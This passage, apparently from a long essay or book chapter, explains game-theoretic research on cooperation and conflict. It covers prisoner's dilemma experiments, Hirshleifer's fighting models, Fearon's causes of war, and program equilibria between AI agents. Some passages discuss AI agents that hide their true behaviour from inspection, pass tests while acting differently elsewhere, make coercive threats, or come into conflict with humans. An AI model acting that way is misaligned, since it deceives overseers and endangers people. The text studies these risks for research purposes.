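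Mixing raised total earnings because lower scorers gained more from it than higher scorers lost. In the first 20 games, people in mixed groups earned about 5.6 points a round more than those in lower-scoring groups and 2.5 points less than those in higher-scoring groups. But higher scorers would have earned more in groups with each other, so letting people choose their partners could have removed the benefit for everyone else.

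Lower scorers seem to have learned partly from what their partners did. People whose earlier partners had opened with cooperation were more likely to do so themselves. Higher scorers punished defection more in mixed groups than when they played only with each other, in that they were less likely to cooperate after a partner had defected on them. Lower scorers reacted to defection in much the same way in both settings.

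Proto and colleagues explain the harsher punishment with a model in which players sometimes lose track of what their strategy requires. Tit-for-tat does better than Grim when errors are rare, because it can return to cooperation after a lapse, while Grim almost never does. When errors are common, renewed cooperation soon breaks down, so forgiving a partner is worth less. As the error rate rises, Grim first gains ground on tit-for-tat, and constant defection gains on both. With these payoffs, only constant defection would survive if players lost track half the time.

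The estimates from the experiment fit this account. Lower scorers made more errors, and groups with more errors used harsher strategies. A capable agent may therefore stop cooperating with a less capable one that means well but is unreliable.

The source of the errors seems to matter. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber found in 2012 that people became more forgiving when the experimenters, rather than the partner, caused some choices to go wrong. Proto and colleagues suggest that punishing these errors is pointless because it can't make the partner more careful.

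### When people can see each other's scores

The players in those mixed groups did not know how well their partners had scored. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of giving players information about their partners' scores. A hundred people took the Raven test and then played 26 repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the same payoffs and continuation probability as before. In three of the six sessions, each player saw their own score and a narrow range containing their partner's.

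Showing the scores reduced cooperation in opening rounds by about 12 percentage points, and the effect was larger when the two scores were further apart. It was clearest among players who saw that they had outscored their partner. There was weaker evidence that lower scorers also cooperated less. Lower scorers earned about 2.3 points less per opening round because of the disclosure, while higher scorers' earnings did not change significantly. In an earlier draft, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2021) estimated that disclosure raised the odds of a lower scorer cooperating with a defector in an opening round by about 80 per cent.

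Higher scorers may have defected out of distrust, because they expected the partner to make mistakes, or to exploit a partner they hoped would cooperate regardless. Both motives produce the same opening move. In the published version, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) favour distrust. If they are right, the distrust was largely misplaced, since the strategy estimates suggest that lower scorers who knew they faced a higher scorer became, if anything, more willing to cooperate conditionally. The 2021 draft also reports that higher scorers learned that defecting did not benefit them, and that cooperation recovered in later games.

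Lambrecht and colleagues ran a second game with 330 other people, in which two players earned points only if they agreed on one of two outcomes, and each preferred a different one. When a player's preferred outcome was worth 48 points and the other 25, players who knew they had the higher score insisted on their own preference more often, and pairs agreed less often. When the outcomes were worth 48 and 12, showing the scores did not significantly reduce agreement, and pairs more often settled on the outcome that favoured the lower scorer. The researchers suggest that the higher scorers may have wanted a fairer division or expected the other player to refuse so small a share, but the choices alone are not enough to determine which.

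## When taking pays better than producing together

The people in those experiments could not seize each other's earnings. An agent that can use force chooses how to divide its effort between producing things and taking what others produce. It may do better by taking, even though everyone would have more if nobody did.

The economist Trygve Haavelmo modelled this choice in 1954. According to *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007), his work had little influence, and research grew only when Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman took up the subject decades later.

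### How much each side spends on fighting

In Hirshleifer's model, each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. Suppose two villages have 100 workers each, and every worker either catches one fish a day or serves as a fighter. All the fish go into one pool. If village A has *F*₁ fighters and village B has *F*₂, A's share of the pool is

*F*₁ᵐ/(*F*₁ᵐ + *F*₂ᵐ).

The number *m* measures how decisive fighting is. If A has twice as many fighters as B, it gets 59 per cent of the fish when *m* is 0.5, 67 per cent when *m* is 1 and 80 per cent when *m* is 2. The formula can also give A's chance of winning the whole pool in a battle, which gets A the same amount of fish on average.

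The villages will not both stay unarmed, because a single fighter would then win the entire pool. To find where they stop, suppose each already has *F* fighters. One more would raise a village's share by about *m*/(4*F*). The pool holds 2(100 − *F*) fish, so the extra fighter brings in *m*(100 − *F*)/(2*F*) of them. But that worker would have caught one fish, and the village would have kept half of it. The village stops adding fighters when the gain equals this loss:

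*m*(100 − *F*)/(2*F*) = 1/2, which gives *F* = 100 × *m*/(1 + *m*).

| *m* | Share of workers who fight | Fish for each village |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | one third | 67 |
| 1 | one half | 50 |
| 2 | two thirds | 33 |

Each village would have 100 fish if neither armed. When both arm, their fighters cancel each other out and the only result is a smaller catch, so this is a social dilemma.

The villages can lose this much without a battle. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that if both expect to divide the pool peacefully, in proportion to their chances of winning, they arm exactly as much as if they expected to fight. They avoid the destruction of a battle but still pay for the fighters. (The next section explains why agents sometimes fight anyway.)

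In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer concludes that two sides can go on like this only if fighting is not too decisive and both have enough to live on. For example, if each village needs 40 fish a day, both survive when *m* is 1 and both starve when *m* is 2.

### The paradox of power

Now suppose A has 140 workers and B has 60. When *m* is 1, each village still has 50 fighters and still gets 50 fish. An extra fighter would bring either village the same gain in fish and the same loss, so both stop adding fighters at 50. Those 50 fighters are 36 per cent of A's workers but 83 per cent of B's.

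Hirshleifer (1991) named this pattern in *The Paradox of Power*. Poorer sides often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. The income gap closes completely in the strong form of the paradox and only narrows in the weak form. The table shows what happens to the two villages as fighting becomes more decisive.

| *m* | A's fighters (of 140) | B's fighters (of 60) | A's fish | B's fish |
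|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 66 | 60 | 41 | 33 |
| 4 | 75 | 60 | 46 | 19 |

When *m* is 2, B would like more fighters than it has workers, so it sends everyone to fight and still falls behind. The strong form of the paradox holds only while the weaker side has more than *m*/(2 + *m*) times as many workers as the stronger side. This threshold is a third when *m* is 1 and half when *m* is 2. When *m* is 4, the paradox fails completely. A gets about 2.5 times as many fish as B, although it started with only 2.3 times as many workers.

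In the first row, B gets more than the 60 fish it could catch if the two had never met, while A gets less than half of the 140 it could catch. Coupling can therefore benefit a weaker agent at a stronger one's expense. Hirshleifer thought the paradox helped explain why political systems redistribute income from the rich to the poor, although goodwill could also play a part.

### Better producers can have less power

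In the earlier example of two villages with 100 workers each and *m* at 1, suppose A's workers learn to catch four fish a day each. A now loses more fish for each worker it takes off the boats, so it cuts its fighters from 50 to 42. B loses no more per worker than before and has a bigger pool to fight over, so it raises its fighters from 50 to 83. B ends up with 167 fish and A with 83, although A catches nearly all of them. In general, the ratio of B's fighters to A's equals the ratio of A's productivity to B's, raised to the power 1/(*m* + 1).

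Garfinkel and Skaperdas see this pattern in much of human history, when kings, lords and knights lived better than the people who grew their food. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, adds that peoples from Central Asia repeatedly invaded richer settled states. The historian Ibn Khaldun built a theory of history on such conquests, in which the conquerors grow soft and fall to the next invaders. But Skaperdas warns against treating the pattern as a law. Some productive societies have also been powerful, and under more general assumptions about production, the less productive side does not always win the larger share.

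In the example, A still gains from fishing better, since it used to get only 50 fish. But Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, describe work by Francisco Gonzalez on cases in which an agent would do better to refuse a superior technology, even a free one, because adopting it would put the agent at a strategic disadvantage. They suggest that this may be why the water mill, which Romans used by the first century, did not become common until the eleventh. Inventions can spread slowly for many other reasons, so the water mill is only suggestive evidence.

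### When the two sides' work is complementary

So far, one village's fish have been a perfect substitute for the other's. Two sides may instead produce things that are worth more together, such as boats and nets. As Heley (2022) sets out in a restatement also called *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer's model allows for this with the formula

total output = (*E*₁^(1/*s*) + *E*₂^(1/*s*))^*s*,

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the numbers of workers who produce, and *s* measures how complementary their work is. When *s* is 1, the formula simply adds the two numbers. When *s* is 2, 100 producers on each side make 400 units instead of 200.

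Equal villages fight just as much when they are complementary. With *s* at 2 and *m* at 1, each still uses half of its workers as fighters. Total output is twice as large, so an extra fighter takes twice as much, but losing a producer also reduces output by twice as much, and the balance stays the same. Each village gets 100 units instead of 50, but fighting still wastes half of what they could have made.

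Complementarity does change the result when the villages are unequal. B's producers are scarcer than A's, so B loses more by moving a worker from production to fighting. With 140 workers in A and 60 in B, A now has about 54 fighters and B only 38, and A therefore gets 58 per cent of the output. This weakens the paradox of power, but both villages are better off than when their work simply added up. A gets 114 units and B gets 81, instead of 50 each.

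Even so, A ends up with less than the 140 units it could have made if it had never met B, although the two could make 383 together if neither armed. Agents can therefore be useful to each other in production without both benefiting from the relationship.

### When neither side arms

Unarmed peace is impossible in these examples because of an assumption about fighting, that one fighter against none takes everything. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, considers an alternative in which each side's share depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of the ratio. A side that makes no effort then keeps something, because it can hide some of its property and an attacker gets tired or distracted. A's share becomes

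1/(1 + e^(*k*(*F*₂ − *F*₁))),

where a larger *k* means that a given advantage counts for more. When both sides are unarmed, the first unit of fighting effort raises a side's share by about *k*/4. In Hirshleifer's example, two sides contest a fixed prize of 100 and *k* is 0.04. The first unit of effort costs 1 and gains 0.01 × 100 = 1, so neither side can do better by arming, and each gets 50.

Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, showed that agents can avoid conflict even when they meet only once and nobody enforces property rights. Neither side arms if the first fighters would barely change how the output is divided and the two sides contribute similar amounts to production at the margin.

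The two villages, each with 100 workers, show why both conditions matter. When both are unarmed, they have 200 fish to divide, and a village loses half a fish by arming its first fighter. Arming is therefore not worthwhile if that fighter raises the village's share by 0.25 percentage points or less. Now suppose that A's workers catch three fish each, so that there are 400 to divide. B still loses half a fish by arming its first fighter, so it gains overall if that fighter raises its share by more than 0.125 points. A gains only if its first fighter raises its share by more than 0.375 points. The less productive village is therefore tempted to arm first, and the peace breaks down if either one arms.

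Terms can be unequal even when there is no fighting. Skaperdas points out that one agent can dominate another while they cooperate. Hirshleifer gives an example of one-sided submission, in which a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side puts about 66 into fighting effort and the second puts in nothing. The second side keeps 7 per cent of the prize, which is better for it than trying to match such a determined opponent.

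### Which capabilities raise fighting

In Hirshleifer's model, the effect of greater capability depends on what the capability is for and who has it. The table starts from two villages with 100 workers each and *m* = 1, and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Fighters (A, B) | Fish (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Both become four times as productive | 50, 50 | 200, 200 |
| Only A becomes four times as productive | 42, 83 | 83, 167 |
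| Both sides' fighters become four times as effective | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Only A's fighters become four times as effective | 33, 67 | 67, 33 |
| Fighting becomes more decisive (*m* = 2) | 67, 67 | 33, 33 |
| Both can put half their catch beyond the other's reach | 25, 25 | 75, 75 |

Fighting rises when a small advantage in force brings a larger gain, and when one side becomes much more productive than a neighbour that can rob it. It falls when agents can protect what they make. When both villages become more productive together, they get richer, but the share of effort they waste on fighting doesn't fall.

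If only A's fighters improve, the total number of fighters doesn't change, but A takes two-thirds of the fish. B responds by fighting harder, which keeps its share well above the one-fifth it would get if both sides still had the same number of fighters.

Better weapons on both sides have no effect in the table because only the ratio of forces matters there. If the difference in forces matters instead, doubling the effectiveness of everyone's fighters has the same effect as doubling *k*, which can end an unarmed peace. It is also often hard to improve protection without improving attack. A wall only protects a village's fish, but guards with spears can also go raiding.

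### Unequal strength and what the strong owe the weak

Philosophers have long disagreed about how unequal strength affects peace and justice. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people fight because they are roughly equal. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or with the help of others, so everyone has some hope of getting what they want by force. Two people who want the same thing become enemies, and each has reason to strike first out of fear. Nobody then farms, because nobody can count on keeping the harvest.

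Hirshleifer's model supports only part of this. When *m* is 1 and the villages' catches add up, two villages of 100 workers have 100 fighters between them, and so do villages of 140 and 60. So over a wide range, equality makes no difference to the amount of fighting. But in villages of 190 and 10, the total number of fighters falls to about 45, so a very large gap does reduce fighting. The small village sends all ten workers to fight and gets 35 fish, more than three times what it could catch alone.

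David Hume imagined a case in which the weak have no such power. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he described creatures that live among humans and can reason, but are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. Hume thought that the "laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently. But we would owe them no justice, and they could have no property that we had to respect. For Hume, the rules of justice exist because they are useful to people who need restraint from one another, and humans would gain nothing by restraining themselves towards these creatures. (A later section asks how much leverage humans would have over advanced AI.)

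David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) bases morality on a contract between self-interested agents who can benefit one another. Nobody may gain by leaving another agent worse off than if the two had never interacted, so bargaining starts from roughly what each would have had without the other. When A's workers catch four fish each and B's catch one, A would have 400 fish alone and B would have 100. Fighting leaves A with 83 and B with 167. Gauthier's agents would start bargaining from 400 and 100, and B could claim nothing for its ability to raid.

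Gauthier justifies this restriction by self-interest, since people who accept terms only under coercion have no reason to keep to them once the coercion stops. This reasoning protects the weak only if the strong have some use for their willing cooperation. Gauthier accepts that animals, and people whose disabilities prevent them from contributing, fall outside this kind of morality.

Critics reply that such theories explain bargaining power but not what anyone is owed. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that giving people shares according to the threats they can make is not a conception of justice. Brian Barry added in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that people usually think justice matters most when power is very unequal. If Hume's creatures found a weapon and could fight back, humans would have a new reason to leave them their homes, but it is hard to believe that taking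 those homes would only then become wrong.

This reply does not change the predictions of Hirshleifer's model, because owing something to others does not by itself make a selfish agent give it to them. Hume's creatures would have to rely on human goodwill, which Hume thought offered little protection in practice. He wrote that their superiority over Indigenous peoples had tempted Europeans to imagine themselves in the same position as the humans in his example, and to throw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity".

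## Why agents fight when a better deal exists

The armed villages of the last section could avoid a battle by dividing their fish according to their chances of winning. Any two sides about to fight know beforehand that fighting will harm them both, so there should be a deal that both prefer. The central puzzle about war, according to Fearon's (1995) *Rationalist Explanations for War*, is why they fight anyway.

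### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B want a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins it with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting itself, whoever wins. A can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both do better with any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7, the bargaining range. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the losses from fighting are *c*₁ for A and *c*₂ for B, the range runs from *p* − *c*₁ to *p* + *c*₂, so its width is the total loss from fighting, *c*₁ + *c*₂.

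Greater fighting power shifts this range but doesn't eliminate it. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range runs from 0.8 to 1. B gets much less, but both sides still prefer a deal to fighting. More destructive weapons widen the range. If A's chance of winning is 0.6 and each side would lose 0.3 from the fighting itself, the range runs from 0.3 to 0.9.

Fearon uses this result against two common explanations of war. The first, that no authority stands over states to stop them, explains why they can fight but not why they would choose to when a deal is better. The second is that both sides expect to gain from fighting. In the example they do, but both would gain more from a deal.

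### Private information and reasons to bluff

Now suppose B doesn't know how strong A is. A wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, fighting still costs each side 0.1, and B can make a single offer. A will accept at least 0.7 if it is strong and at least 0.3 if it is weak. An offer of 0.7 guarantees peace and leaves B with 0.3. If B offers 0.3 instead, it keeps 0.7 if A is weak, but if A is strong, A fights and B can expect only 0.1. If B thinks the chance that A is strong is below two-thirds, the low offer is better on average, so B makes it and knowingly accepts some risk of war.

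If A is strong, B would do better to know it, since B would then offer 0.7 and keep 0.3. But A can't prove its strength by announcing it, because a weak A would make the same announcement to get 0.7 instead of 0.3. Fearon therefore argues that an explanation of fighting must include both the missing information and whatever stops the two sides from sharing it.

Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. Fearon points out that Japanese leaders could not correct this opinion. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

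Uncertainty about the opponent doesn't explain some wars well. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually knew each other's strength and determination well. In the 1930s, Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. Powell concludes that some opponents would fight even if they knew everything about each other.

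### When a promise cannot bind

A *commitment problem* arises when both sides would prefer an agreement, but it fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it. The most important case is a shift in power.

Suppose the prize is now worth 1 in every period, the winner of a war keeps it for good, and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. A's chance of winning is 0.6 today but will be 0.9 from the next period on. If B fights today, it can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 per period. If B waits, A can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per period from fighting and will accept nothing less, so B will get at most 0.2. A's best credible offer is therefore the whole prize today and 0.2 per period afterwards.

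Over *N* periods, B can expect 0.3*N* from fighting and at most 1 + 0.2(*N* − 1) from peace. The two are equal when *N* is 8, so B fights if *N* is greater than 8.

War gives A an average of 0.5 per period and B 0.3. Both would prefer a permanent split of 0.6 and 0.4, but A would break that agreement as soon as it became stronger. Fearon stresses that B fights to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it expects no later attack.

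Foresight makes this problem worse. If B looked only five periods ahead, it would take the whole prize today and not fight, because peace would give it 1.8 and fighting only 1.5. If it looked twenty periods ahead, it would fight.

Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power lead to several kinds of war. Roughly, bargaining fails when one side's gain in what it can get by force exceeds what peace saves. In the example, A's gain is 0.3 per period and peace saves 0.2. If A's chance of winning rose only to 0.8, B could still get 0.3 per period later and would have no reason to fight. A slower shift also makes war less likely. If the chance rose from 0.6 to 0.9 in three equal steps, A could give B the whole prize for three periods, and B would fight only if the future were longer than 24 periods. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that both information failures and commitment problems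 are especially likely between humans and AI, which a later section discusses.

An advantage to striking first can also make peace impossible to keep. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize of 1, each loses 0.1 by fighting, and A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.5 if B does. A then needs at least 0.65 to leave B alone, and B needs at least 0.4 to leave A alone, which adds up to more than the prize. The prospect of future dealings may not help, because the victim of a successful first strike may not survive to retaliate. Fearon doubts that leaders have often faced such an extreme case, even in July 1914. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often narrows the range of workable deals, which makes other problems harder to solve.

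Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. If both sides must stay armed forever to keep the peace, as the villages did, a war that removes the threat may use fewer resources in the long run than staying armed.

### Prizes that cannot be divided

Two countries might both claim a holy site that neither will share. Fearon accepts that this could cause a war but thinks it rarely does, because the sides can usually add money or other issues to the deal, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

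Powell argues that the problem with indivisible prizes is really one of commitment. In the first example, a lottery that gave A the prize with probability 0.6 would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from war. But if B lost the draw, it would get nothing by accepting the result and could expect 0.3 by fighting.

Clifton (2020) suggests in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems could run a war simulator that both sides trust and give the prize to the simulated winner. The simulation would replace the battle, but the loser would still need to be bound by the result.

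### Which causes greater capability could remove

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* presents a taxonomy, developed with Martin and DiGiovanni, of reasons rational agents might end up with an outcome worse for all of them than some alternative. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities or better.) A rational agent here chooses whatever gives it the best average result according to its beliefs. The taxonomy is meant to cover every case except a few implausible ones, such as an agent that refuses to cooperate because it fears the other side punishes cooperators.

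The table lists the main causes, along with preferences that make conflict attractive in itself, which Clifton treats separately.

| Cause | What would remove it | Does greater capability help? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Disclosure that the other side can check | Often, unless disclosure is too difficult or exposes a weakness |
| Inability to commit | Binding promises that depend on what the other side does | Often, if each side can verify the other's promise |
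| Indivisible prize | A lottery whose result binds both sides | Yes, if they can commit |
| Settling on a bad equilibrium | Agreeing to switch to a better one | Probably, since both want to switch |
| Incompatible demands | Knowing the other's commitments before making one's own | Not reliably |
| Preference for harm | Different preferences | No |

### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs may be able to make promises that people and states cannot. Dafoe and colleagues point out that in the standard prisoner's dilemma, one binding promise can be enough for both players to cooperate. If A commits to cooperate if and only if B does, B gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates. But if both players want to wait for the other's choice, the promises become circular.

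In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how programs can avoid this. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. Suppose both submit the same one: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The argument has three steps:

1. Each program finds that the other is identical, so both cooperate and each player gets 3.
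2. If A submits any different program, B's program defects. A then gets at most 1.
3. The same is true for B, so neither player can gain by changing its program alone.

This is a *program equilibrium*, an equilibrium in the choice of programs. Mutual cooperation is now stable even though the players meet only once, no court enforces cooperation and neither player cares about the other. But two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, and the cooperative equilibrium is fragile because an extra space in one program would make both defect.

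*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that search for proofs about each other instead of matching text. One, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof, within a maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit it, because the proof system proves only true statements.

When two copies of DupocBot meet, each seems to need proof that the other will cooperate before it can cooperate itself. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, resolves this circularity. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. If there were a short enough proof of this, both copies would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By a version of Löb's theorem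 for proofs of limited length, such a proof exists if the programs can search far enough, so both copies find it and cooperate.

A program's default choice can greatly affect the outcome. CupodBot does the reverse of DupocBot, cooperating unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when the two meet, DupocBot defects and gets 5, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns any proof that one program needs into an equally long proof that the other needs, so both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that it would cooperate, which is impossible. Both searches therefore fail, and each program makes its default choice.

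A program can also run its opponent instead of proving things about it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a program by Caspar Oesterheld that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program's move against it and copies that move. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other for ever. If it is 1 per cent, a player that always defects against this program gets 1.04 on average, instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating.

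All these programs rely on accurate information about what the other will do. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change their programs' behaviour without detection, the only stable outcomes are those that were already stable in the original game (leaving aside random choices). In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a program from outside may not be enough, since it could behave well on the test cases and differently elsewhere. Greater capability could help agents inspect each other, but also help them hide what they will do.

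DiGiovanni and Clifton note that, in practice, an agent must also prove that the code it has shared is the code that controls it. A neural network's commitments may be spread across its parameters in a form that an agent trained elsewhere cannot read.

### When disclosure exposes a weakness

If A can prove how strong it is, the earlier information problem may disappear. If A is strong, it will show its strength to get a better offer. B can therefore infer that A is weak if A reveals nothing, so B doesn't need a war to learn A's strength.

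Sharing evidence to avoid a fight fails when the same evidence would reveal something dangerous. In an example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, a country could avoid war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also learn where its defences are weakest. Its rival would launch a surprise attack only if it knew where to strike. The strong country may therefore refuse the inspection, even if it reasons well, and end up in a war that both sides would rather avoid.

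DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals its information only to a partner that has committed to revealing its own and keeping to an agreement. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with this ability always have an equilibrium that wastes nothing. For example, AI agents might put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what both agents have agreed to reveal. If a copy tried to send anything else, the box would erase its contents.

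Today's AI systems and human institutions cannot do this, and very advanced systems may not always manage it either. Clifton suggests that running resource-intensive simulations of a complex civilisation might be the only way to find out how willing it is to fight.

### Commitments made too early

Even perfect commitment does not determine how agents will share the gains from cooperation. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, cite a 2010 result by Kalai and colleagues that agents with conditional commitments and no private information always have an efficient equilibrium. There are usually many such equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs could use a shared random signal so that both cooperate 40 per cent of the time and A defects while B cooperates the other 60 per cent. A's average payoff is then 4.2 and B's is 1.2. B's player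 would accept this if the alternative were mutual defection, which gives each player 1. Each side therefore has a reason to commit to the division it prefers before the other does.

The usual model of such fights is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so both want to do it first. Clifton (2020) uses Daniel Kokotajlo's term *commitment race* for this and warns that AI systems, or the people in charge of them, may face it when they make threats or demands.

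A driver who is more than 90 per cent sure that the other will swerve is better off driving on. If both drivers are that confident, they both drive on and crash, although each reasoned correctly from their beliefs. Greater intelligence improves an agent's predictions, but the other agent may be just as intelligent and may be committing at the same moment. Waiting to learn more is also risky, because the other agent may commit first and leave the one that waited having to give way.

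Transparency can make the race better or worse. If each side can watch the other, it may notice a dangerous commitment while there is still time to respond. But a commitment can only make the other side give way if they can see it, so transparency also makes such commitments more useful. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) similarly notes that letting agents simulate each other can leave them worse off by making new threats possible.

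There are several proposals for making these clashes less likely or less harmful:

- *Boomerang* proposes a compulsory delay before commitments become binding. At the end of it, each agent decides whether to confirm or withdraw its commitment, and that decision can depend on what the others decide.
- Clifton suggests back-up commitments, under which agents whose first demands clash go to a second round of bargaining.
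- Clifton also describes *surrogate goals*. Designers would make an AI respond to a threat against something harmless, such as a threat to simulate clouds, as it would to a threat against what its overseers really value. If someone then carried out the threat, little harm would follow.

The first two work only if both sides adopt a suitable procedure before they commit to anything else.

### Different ideas of fairness

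Agents can also make incompatible demands because each is trying to be fair. Suppose two companies separately train AI systems to negotiate for them, and there are two possible contracts. One is worth 8 to the first company and 2 to the second, and the other is worth 4 to each. If the systems don't agree, both companies get nothing.

| Rule for choosing | Choice | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
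| Largest total | First contract | 8, 2 |
| Best result for whoever gets least | Second contract | 4, 4 |
| Largest product of the two payoffs | Coin toss between the contracts | 6, 3 |

Each rule treats the companies impartially, and the third is the Nash bargaining solution from an earlier section. If one system insists on the largest total and the other on equality, neither company gets anything.

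Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, show that learning methods designed to produce cooperation can fail when agents disagree about which deal is fair. Researchers had mostly tested these methods in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where the cooperative outcome is obvious. When a bargaining game treats both sides alike and they can toss a coin, every impartial rule allows the same even split, but in unequal games the rules may recommend different deals.

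Stastny and colleagues also trained agents that could follow more than one rule of fairness, and these cooperated significantly more. But the more types of partner an agent is willing to cooperate with, the easier it is to exploit. If the second company's system will accept any reasonable rule, the first company gains by training its own system to accept only the largest total.

More intelligence would help each system understand the other's rule, and a system that knew the other would never give way might prefer 2 to nothing. But more intelligence would not show which rule is right, and it would come too late if both systems had already committed.

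### Agents that want others to lose

An agent that values another's losses has less reason to avoid fighting, because fighting also harms the other agent. In the first example, any split giving A between 0.5 and 0.7 was better for both than war. Suppose A cares as much about reducing B's payoff as about raising its own. A then prefers peace only if it gets more than 0.6, which eliminates half the range. If B feels the same way about A, no split is better for both than fighting, because the game has become zero-sum.

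Agents can also fight because they are unforgiving. If two agents favour different deals, and each would rather punish the other for ever than accept any deal but its favourite, they will fight even if they know everything about each other.

Clifton thinks that completely spiteful or unforgiving agents are unlikely, but milder versions also narrow the range and make every other cause of conflict more dangerous. Training could produce them by accident. If developers keep whichever agents score highest relative to the others, an agent can improve its chances by giving up some of its own points to cost its rivals more. Making such an agent more capable would help it do harm more efficiently. (The next section asks whether greater capability might change its goals.)

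### Would very capable agents avoid the waste?

If war would waste 0.2, the agents could share that amount by avoiding it. The more they could lose, the more reason they have to look for a deal. Very capable agents would also have more ways to reach one. They could let copies of themselves inspect each other, or jointly build a successor whose only goal is to carry out their treaty. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that an efficient equilibrium always exists if the agents have strong enough tools for disclosure and commitment.

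This argument assumes that each side can verify what the other reveals, that they settle on the same deal, and that each would lose by fighting. It also assumes that they have these tools before they have a reason to strike. In the power-shift example, A must be able to bind its future self before B's last chance to attack.

The opposing argument is that agents may not reach an efficient equilibrium even when one exists. An agent may have to commit before it knows what an equally capable agent has committed to, and greater intelligence does not remove that uncertainty when both choose at once. The argument assumes that the agents cannot wait or take back their commitments, and that trying to claim the better share first is worth the risk.

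Higher stakes should make agents more careful about that risk. In the equilibrium of Chicken where both drivers choose at random, each drives on 10 per cent of the time, so they crash in 1 game out of 100. If the loss from a crash were 100 instead of 10, each would drive on only 1 per cent of the time, and they would crash in 1 game out of 10,000. But this depends on each driver having accurate beliefs about the other. If each is wrongly certain that the other will swerve, they will crash however large the loss.

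The risk of conflict therefore depends heavily on the order in which AI systems gain capabilities. Clifton warns that they might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect one another or design trustworthy successors, in which case they would be little better than humans at avoiding war. Even a system that could make itself transparent might delay doing so if the work would let a rival get ahead. Partial progress can also be dangerous, because agents whose threats have become more credible may make more threats and carry out more of them.

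## Whether greater capability brings goals closer together

The agents in the last section mostly kept their goals, and greater intelligence changed only how they pursued them. If greater intelligence also made their goals more similar, many of their conflicts would disappear without bargaining.

Many AI safety researchers doubt that greater capability would bring agents' goals closer together. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued for the *orthogonality thesis*, the view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The usual example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It could understand physics and people better than anyone and still use all that knowledge to make paperclips. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) relates the idea to David Hume's view that reason serves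 the passions and cannot produce them.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so one can accept it and still expect the capable agents that people build to have similar goals. The thesis also has exceptions, such as an agent that wanted above all to be stupid, which would not stay intelligent for long.

### Shared means and shared ends

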